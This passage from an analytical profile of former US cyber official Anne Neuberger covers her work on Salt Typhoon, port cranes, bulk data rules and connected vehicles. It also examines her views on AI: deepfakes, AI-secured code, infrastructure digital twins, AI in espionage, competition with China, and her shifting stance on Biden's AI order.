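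The minimum security requirements that Neuberger championed depended on each agency's existing legal powers and worked better in some industries than in others. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after three states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

The other campaign, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, was espionage against telephone and internet companies. Neuberger gave reporters much of what the public learned about its scale. On 4 December 2024 she said that the hackers had broken into at least eight American companies, and on 27 December she raised the number to nine. At one company, she said, a single administrator's account had given them access to more than 100,000 routers. She said the hackers could locate phones around Washington and work out which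 belonged to officials worth spying on, and that they had probably targeted the calls and texts of fewer than 100 people.

Neuberger argued that the campaign had shown voluntary security measures were inadequate, and supported binding rules for telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. It reversed the ruling that November under the chairman Trump had chosen.

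These briefings are good evidence that Neuberger led the White House's public response. They show less about the investigations, which the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the companies conducted.

### Port cranes

In February 2024 Neuberger also took the lead in explaining a policy on Chinese equipment. Chinese manufacturers had built nearly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports. Operators can control, service and program many of these cranes remotely, so an intruder might be able to as well. On 21 February Biden signed an executive order that let the Coast Guard require ports and ships to fix cyber weaknesses, and that required ports and ships to report attacks. The Coast Guard also issued security instructions to owners of the Chinese cranes. The administration planned to spend more than $20 billion on ports over five years, and a Japanese company's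 American subsidiary planned to build cranes in the United States again.

Neuberger briefed reporters with the head of the Coast Guard's cyber command. The port authorities' trade association replied that it knew of no security breach involving a crane. The lack of known breaches is evidence about past harm, but the order addressed what China could do in a conflict, and a capability China had not yet used would leave no record of breaches.

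The case complicates a division in which Neuberger handled hackers and Chhabra handled Chinese products. Chhabra's portfolio included foreign communications technology, and a crane that its maker can update over a network raises much the same concern. The port policy was distinctive because the order relied on security requirements for infrastructure, which was Neuberger's usual approach, and left the Chinese cranes in place.

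### The bulk data order

Biden signed Executive Order 14117, on Americans' bulk sensitive personal data, a week after the port order. Foreign governments may be able to buy such data from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. A spy agency that can buy location data from phones around Washington, for example, has less need to break into a telephone company to get it.

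The order raised concerns that countries could use AI to search large data sets for people to blackmail, recruit or track, and could use the data to train better AI systems. Combining data sets can reveal the identities of people whose names a seller has removed, so the restrictions also cover anonymised and encrypted data.

Biden left the details to the Justice Department, whose rule took effect on 8 April 2025, with further auditing duties following in October. The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies when the data involved in a company's dealings over twelve months exceed these thresholds:

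| Type of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

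There is no minimum for certain data about the government, such as locations at listed sensitive sites or data that a seller markets as being about federal employees.

Suppose an American app company holds the location histories of 1,500 phones. It may not sell them to a broker in Beijing, and it may hire a Chinese cloud company to handle them only if it follows security requirements designed to keep usable data out of Chinese hands. If it has only 800 histories, neither restriction applies unless some of the data fall into the government category. The company can still sell all 1,500 to an American buyer, because the rule leaves most of the domestic trade alone. It can also sell them to a broker in a third country if the contract forbids resale to a country of concern.

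No public source names the NSC office that led work on the order. Han, reporting for the South China Morning Post, attributed the White House's explanation to unnamed senior officials. The evidence leans towards Chhabra's directorate. His Aspen Security Forum biography credits him with leading policy on data security, although it does not mention this order. The legal basis also suggests his directorate, because *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024) expanded a national emergency that Trump had declared in 2019 over foreign communications technology, another subject in Chhabra's portfolio.

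Neuberger's office also had good reason to be involved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the security requirements, such as encryption and stronger log-ins, and the order was meant to thwart the same spies her office was trying to keep out of telephone networks. Both offices probably took part in the interagency process, but nothing public shows which of them chaired it.

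### Connected vehicles

It is also unclear which NSC office was behind the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate with outside networks. Sullivan and Raimondo were the rule's public faces, and no public source identifies the office. Officials feared that China could use the cars to collect data on drivers and roads, or interfere with the cars themselves. The final rule, issued in January 2025, bans passenger cars containing certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027 and certain hardware from model year 2030. It relies on the 2019 emergency, which again suggests that Chhabra's directorate handled it. But when Sullivan presented the proposal to reporters in September 2024, he cited evidence that China had planted malicious software in American infrastructure, which was Neuberger's subject.

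## What has Neuberger said about AI?

Neuberger has talked about AI mostly in connection with computer security: faked recordings, faulty software, and attacks on power and water systems. She has also written about AI in espionage and spoken about competition with China. Her views have changed little since 2023, except on Biden's AI executive order. She defended the order in office and, according to Axios, criticized it after joining an investment firm whose founders disliked it.

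In office, Neuberger usually described AI as a mixture of "promise" and "peril". She used both words at a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) forum in September, on Voice of America that November and at Harvard Law School the following April. Her examples of the promise were mostly medical, such as earlier detection of cancer and heart disease.

### Extinction and nearer dangers

Neuberger made her most detailed early comments on the dangers of AI in CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*, a podcast interview from about the start of June 2023. A few days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had released a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading figures in AI had signed it. The interviewer asked whether she agreed, and then whether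 she believed AI posed a risk to the human species. She did not answer yes or no to either question, but said that AI posed "great risk" and "has elements that we don't understand".

When asked if she was an AI doomer, Neuberger said "I'm not generally a doomer" and added that it would be hard to be one while responding to national cyberattacks. Her immediate worries were malware, more precise deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), fraudulent emails tailored to their victims, and biological weapons.

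The interviewer also raised a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Neuberger said that officials were still considering which tools suited which threats. She said the White House had already given AI companies classified briefings on cybersecurity and discussed with them how to guard against disloyal employees. Her answers suggest she preferred problems that officials could work on at once. They don't show what she privately thought about extinction, because she was speaking for the president and had little freedom to speculate.

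### Deepfakes and watermarks

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Discussing it in the CyberScoop interview, Neuberger said people had to learn to pause before believing or sharing a picture. She said officials had to reply faster, as the local fire department had done, because "a formally coordinated statement is never going to work". She also said both real and AI-generated material should carry marks showing where it came from.

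She compared these marks to the padlock that a web browser shows when a connection is secure. She said AI companies should take the lead because they know which content their systems have generated. In November she said in VOA's *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in 'Promise, Peril'* that a visible watermark would alert the viewer, while an invisible one would let a social media platform identify and label the image even if somebody had tried to remove the mark. Companies had promised Biden to start marking what their systems produced.

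The padlock comparison is imperfect because a missing padlock is a useful warning, whereas a missing watermark does not show that a picture is real. A forger can choose a tool that doesn't add one. Marking authentic pictures, which Neuberger also favoured, avoids this problem only once most of them carry the mark.

Voice cloning, using AI to imitate a particular person's speech, is even harder to address because people can't see a label on a phone call. In January 2024 a faked recording of Biden urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The next month, according to CyberScoop's *White House ramping up efforts to combat deepfakes*, Neuberger said the White House had held an event on defences against voice cloning. She still wanted companies to do more, but was now also looking to Congress for the "new laws we need for this very new space".

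At Harvard in April 2024, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain pressed Neuberger on whether deepfakes could disrupt that year's presidential election. *Biden National Security Official Discusses AI and Cybersecurity*, a Harvard Crimson report by Nakoulima, Olmos and Yoon, quotes her reply, "It is a hard problem." She said the government could pass intelligence about foreign disinformation to social media companies through law enforcement, but called the subject "a particularly fraught area for governments". She didn't explain why, but an administration that decided which election videos were fake would be judging material about its own opponents. She also wanted the government to set a standard for digital identity documents, so that people could prove who they were online.

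### Writing and repairing code

At the Chamber of Commerce forum, Neuberger argued that AI could make software safer. Programmers make mistakes, and hackers use some of them to break in. Developers could train models to write more secure code and use them to find and fix existing flaws faster. "If we leave it to humans, we may continue to have errors," she said. Businesses could also use AI to detect unusual activity on their networks.

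At the CES electronics show in January 2024, Neuberger said that the rules for AI could draw on the government's approach to cybersecurity. Bloomberg Law reported that she thought companies and the government should work together to encourage innovation while protecting consumers from attacks. At Harvard three months later, she said the AI executive order dealt with risks early because it is "far harder" to add security, safety and trust afterwards. Much of her work on infrastructure had involved the same difficulty, since companies had connected old equipment to the internet and then had to protect it.

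The analogy with ordinary software works less well for patching flaws. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in a program and replace them, but an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no single line accounts for a harmful answer. Neuberger's point about acting early still applies, and may even be stronger for AI.

### Digital twins of power and water systems

After leaving office, Neuberger became a lecturer at Stanford and began to speak more bluntly. On 4 June 2025 she told the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a conference on technology and security, that she had no confidence that any part of American infrastructure could withstand a cyberattack. Route Fifty's *'I do not have confidence' that US infrastructure is cyber-secure* reports her reasons: much of the technology was old, some had never been meant for the internet, and companies protected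 the machinery that runs a plant less well than their office computers. Asked about the Trump administration's staff cuts, she said it was "never a good time to lose talented cyber defenders". But she also saw an opportunity to use AI to close security holes in the most critical systems.

She set out the plan that August in *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs that Village Voice News, a Guyanese newspaper, reprinted. She begins by noting that China's censorship system, the Great Firewall, can also detect malicious code on its way to a power station, while US law forbids the government to monitor most private networks without the owners' consent. American officials therefore cannot see how well thousands of companies have protected themselves. She argues that a president who doubts the country's defences cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, because the other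 side may hit back harder.

Her remedy is the "digital twin", a virtual copy of a physical system that sensors keep up to date. Rolls-Royce uses twins to monitor its jet engines, and Singapore has built one for its water and power plants. Neuberger wants the United States to build them for several hundred of its most sensitive systems, with the owners' agreement. AI makes this more practical because it can model larger and more complicated systems.

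To build a digital twin of a city's water supply, for example, engineers would copy its pumps, valves and control software. They would then attack the copy in many different ways, without endangering the real supply, to see which flaws let an intruder cut off the water. The water company could repair those flaws first. Afterwards the twin would serve as a record of normal behaviour, so that an odd change in pressure or a valve opening at the wrong time could reveal an intruder. With enough twins, a president could estimate how the country would hold up under a sustained attack. Neuberger proposed that the Energy Department start with the electricity grid, which it already has models of.

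Alongside the plan, Neuberger proposed tougher measures in a 2025 lecture at Stanford, according to the *Event Recap* from CISAC, the university's security centre. She called for a national system to detect and block attacks on the most critical infrastructure as they happen, and wanted the government to state which attacks would bring retaliation. She also suggested research on whether companies should be allowed, under regulation, to hack back at the criminals who attack them.

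Neuberger acknowledges that digital twins would require information that companies may regard as secret, and that even defences improved by AI cannot entirely remove China's advantage. Two further problems seem at least as serious. Accurate, current models showing how to disable American infrastructure would be very valuable to spies, so the twins would need better protection than many of the systems they copy. The plants in greatest need of help may also be the hardest to model. Her example of a weak target is a small-town water plant in Ohio that runs outdated software with default passwords. Such a plant needs money and staff, and doesn't need a simulation to learn that it should change its passwords.

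That example shows the weakest point in her hopes for AI in cyber defence. AI can help defenders find flaws faster, but it can help attackers too, and a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. Her 2023 argument is strong for modern software that its maker updates over the internet, because AI can also help write the repair. But to fix a twenty-year-old controller in a pumping station, the owner may have to buy new equipment or interrupt the service. Advances in AI could therefore make new software safer while leaving old infrastructure in more danger, at least for some years. Neuberger sees the danger as well as the opportunity. When Foreign Affairs interviewed her for its podcast in September 2025, it summarised her as warning that, as AI improved, the threat of a paralysing cyberattack had never been higher.

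Policy has also moved away from what she supports. Two days after her speech at the AI Expo, Trump cancelled the Energy Department pilot from her January 2025 cybersecurity order. In her August essay, she asked the department to take on a larger version of the same job.

### AI and espionage

Neuberger made her most developed argument about AI while in office in *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2025, her last month in the job. She begins with the early 1950s, when the United States could no longer see what was happening inside the Soviet Union. German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War were out of date, and existing surveillance could not get into Soviet airspace. In response, the government built the U-2 spy plane within a few years. She thinks AI calls for a similar effort.

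She first argues that intelligence agencies now collect more than people can read. AI can search this material for signs of a missile launch or a troop movement and alert an analyst in time, and it can also translate and summarise. Her best example is Israel's theft of part of Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018. Israel took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, nearly all in Persian, and specialists spent months translating them and picking out what mattered. She estimates that today's AI could do both in days or perhaps hours, leaving the specialists to work out what the documents meant.

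She also suggested that policymakers could query the reports directly through a tool like ChatGPT that cites its sources. In an interview recorded for a security forum in New Zealand in October 2025, she said this would make existing assessments more accessible without replacing new analysis, according to The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025).

Neuberger also warns that China can train its AI systems on personal data that a democracy would not let its agencies collect. Open models, which anybody can download, give hackers and hostile governments cheap access to powerful AI. She expects America's intelligence models to become targets, so she says the agencies must keep testing them for weaknesses. She concludes that waiting for the technology to mature is a risk. She argues that the agencies should adapt commercial models using classified data, because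 private companies, unlike in the 1950s, now lead the field. She also wants analysts to stay in charge, clear rules for handling Americans' data, and money from Congress for trials and testing.

The argument is most convincing on translation, where a specialist can check a doubtful passage against the original. It is weaker on the tool for policymakers. An analyst briefing a president can explain that a judgement rests on one unreliable informant, but a short summary can easily lose that warning. References help only if the reader checks them, and the officials who most want quick answers are also the least likely to have time to check. Neuberger's view of risk, formed at the NSA, may explain why she would accept that risk. The Strategist quotes her as saying that the job was to "take risk eyes wide open".

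### Competition and agreement with China

In the VOA interview on 29 November 2023, Neuberger welcomed the results of Biden's meeting with Xi earlier that month, saying there had been "very good discussions" about a working group on "appropriate guardrails and guidelines" for AI. Her hopes have largely not been met. The Geneva talks produced no agreement. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026, and that July Reuters reported plans for further talks before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After the visit, Prescott complained in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), that both governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

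The Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, which dates from after Neuberger became a full-time investor in June 2026, presents her as rejecting the usual question of whether America is ahead. She argues that winning depends partly on building the best model, but also on whether other countries choose American technology and whether the United States knows which benefits to share and where to keep its lead.

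She made a similar case that June in a post for her new employer, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). She wrote that people were "increasingly adopting open source Chinese models", though the share depends on what one measures. She also wrote that America's allies no longer wanted just to buy its technology, but wanted joint ventures and a part in production.

Her employer would profit if governments took this advice. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, defence and cybersecurity companies, and Neuberger wrote that the most innovative of them "require a global footprint to succeed". The July podcast *a16z Goes Global* (Horowitz, Neuberger and colleagues, 2026) covers both the firm's own international expansion and the case for American technology abroad. Axios reported in *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (June 2026) that foreign governments' investment funds increasingly put money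 into venture firms and invest alongside them.

Still, she did not adopt the idea for the job. In 2023 she told VOA that she wanted American technology companies to speed up digital projects in developing countries. In May 2025, before any connection with the firm was announced, she published an article arguing that China was still winning the contest over 5G and 6G networks, which also depends on whose equipment other countries buy. The firm's interest is a reason to examine the hard decisions her argument leaves open, about which products to hold back and from whom. Selling widely and staying ahead can conflict, as they did over advanced chips.

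Neuberger told the Chicago Council that AI was making expensive equipment such as aircraft carriers and fighter jets less important in war. Ukraine had used drones, commercial technology and AI to challenge a larger military. She wants the armed forces to revise their doctrine on autonomous weapons and human control now, before a disaster forces them to. She made a similar call at Harvard for early rules on AI in general.

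### Her change of position on the AI executive order

Neuberger praised the AI executive order repeatedly while she worked for Biden. In November 2023 she called it "game-changing". At Harvard in April 2024 she said Biden had wanted officials to grapple with "the promise and the peril". She contrasted European governments, which were "very focused on the risks, less on the promotion", with the American approach of "let's use the tech". In *Spy vs. AI* she credited the order with giving national security agencies the guidance they needed to use AI ethically and safely.

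Neuberger became a part-time adviser to Andreessen Horowitz in the summer of 2025 (Axios, *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz*, 2025), and a full partner and its first head of global affairs in June 2026. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had supported Trump in 2024. Axios' June 2026 article described the order as apparently the founders' "breaking point with Biden". Neuberger acknowledged the rift and, Axios wrote, implied that she had not fully supported the order because she believed it had focused on AI's risks, effectively to the exclusion of its benefits.

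Axios was paraphrasing, and she may have said something milder. If the paraphrase is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with her remarks at Harvard in April 2024, when she held up the administration's approach as better than Europe's because it promoted the technology. That went further than the loyal defence officials often give of an order when they think some of its provisions are too heavy. The criticism also overstates the case against the order, which supported AI in cyber defence, as she herself pointed out when she left office.

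She may have had doubts all along, changed her mind later, or wanted to reassure her new colleagues. The public record doesn't show which, but the timing is a good reason to discount the later version. She has been enthusiastic about AI's benefits since 2023, so the change was in her public verdict on the order.

Horowitz told Axios that Neuberger had played a small part in the order, and that the firm had regularly worked with her on national security. He had an obvious motive to distance a new partner from a policy he opposed, and he was not in the government when officials wrote it. Bloomberg Law described her as "involved in crafting" the order a few months after Biden signed it, when having worked on it was not embarrassing. Both accounts can be true if she worked on only some of its provisions. Stanford's biography fits that reading, since it describes her as responsible for "components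 of AI policy".
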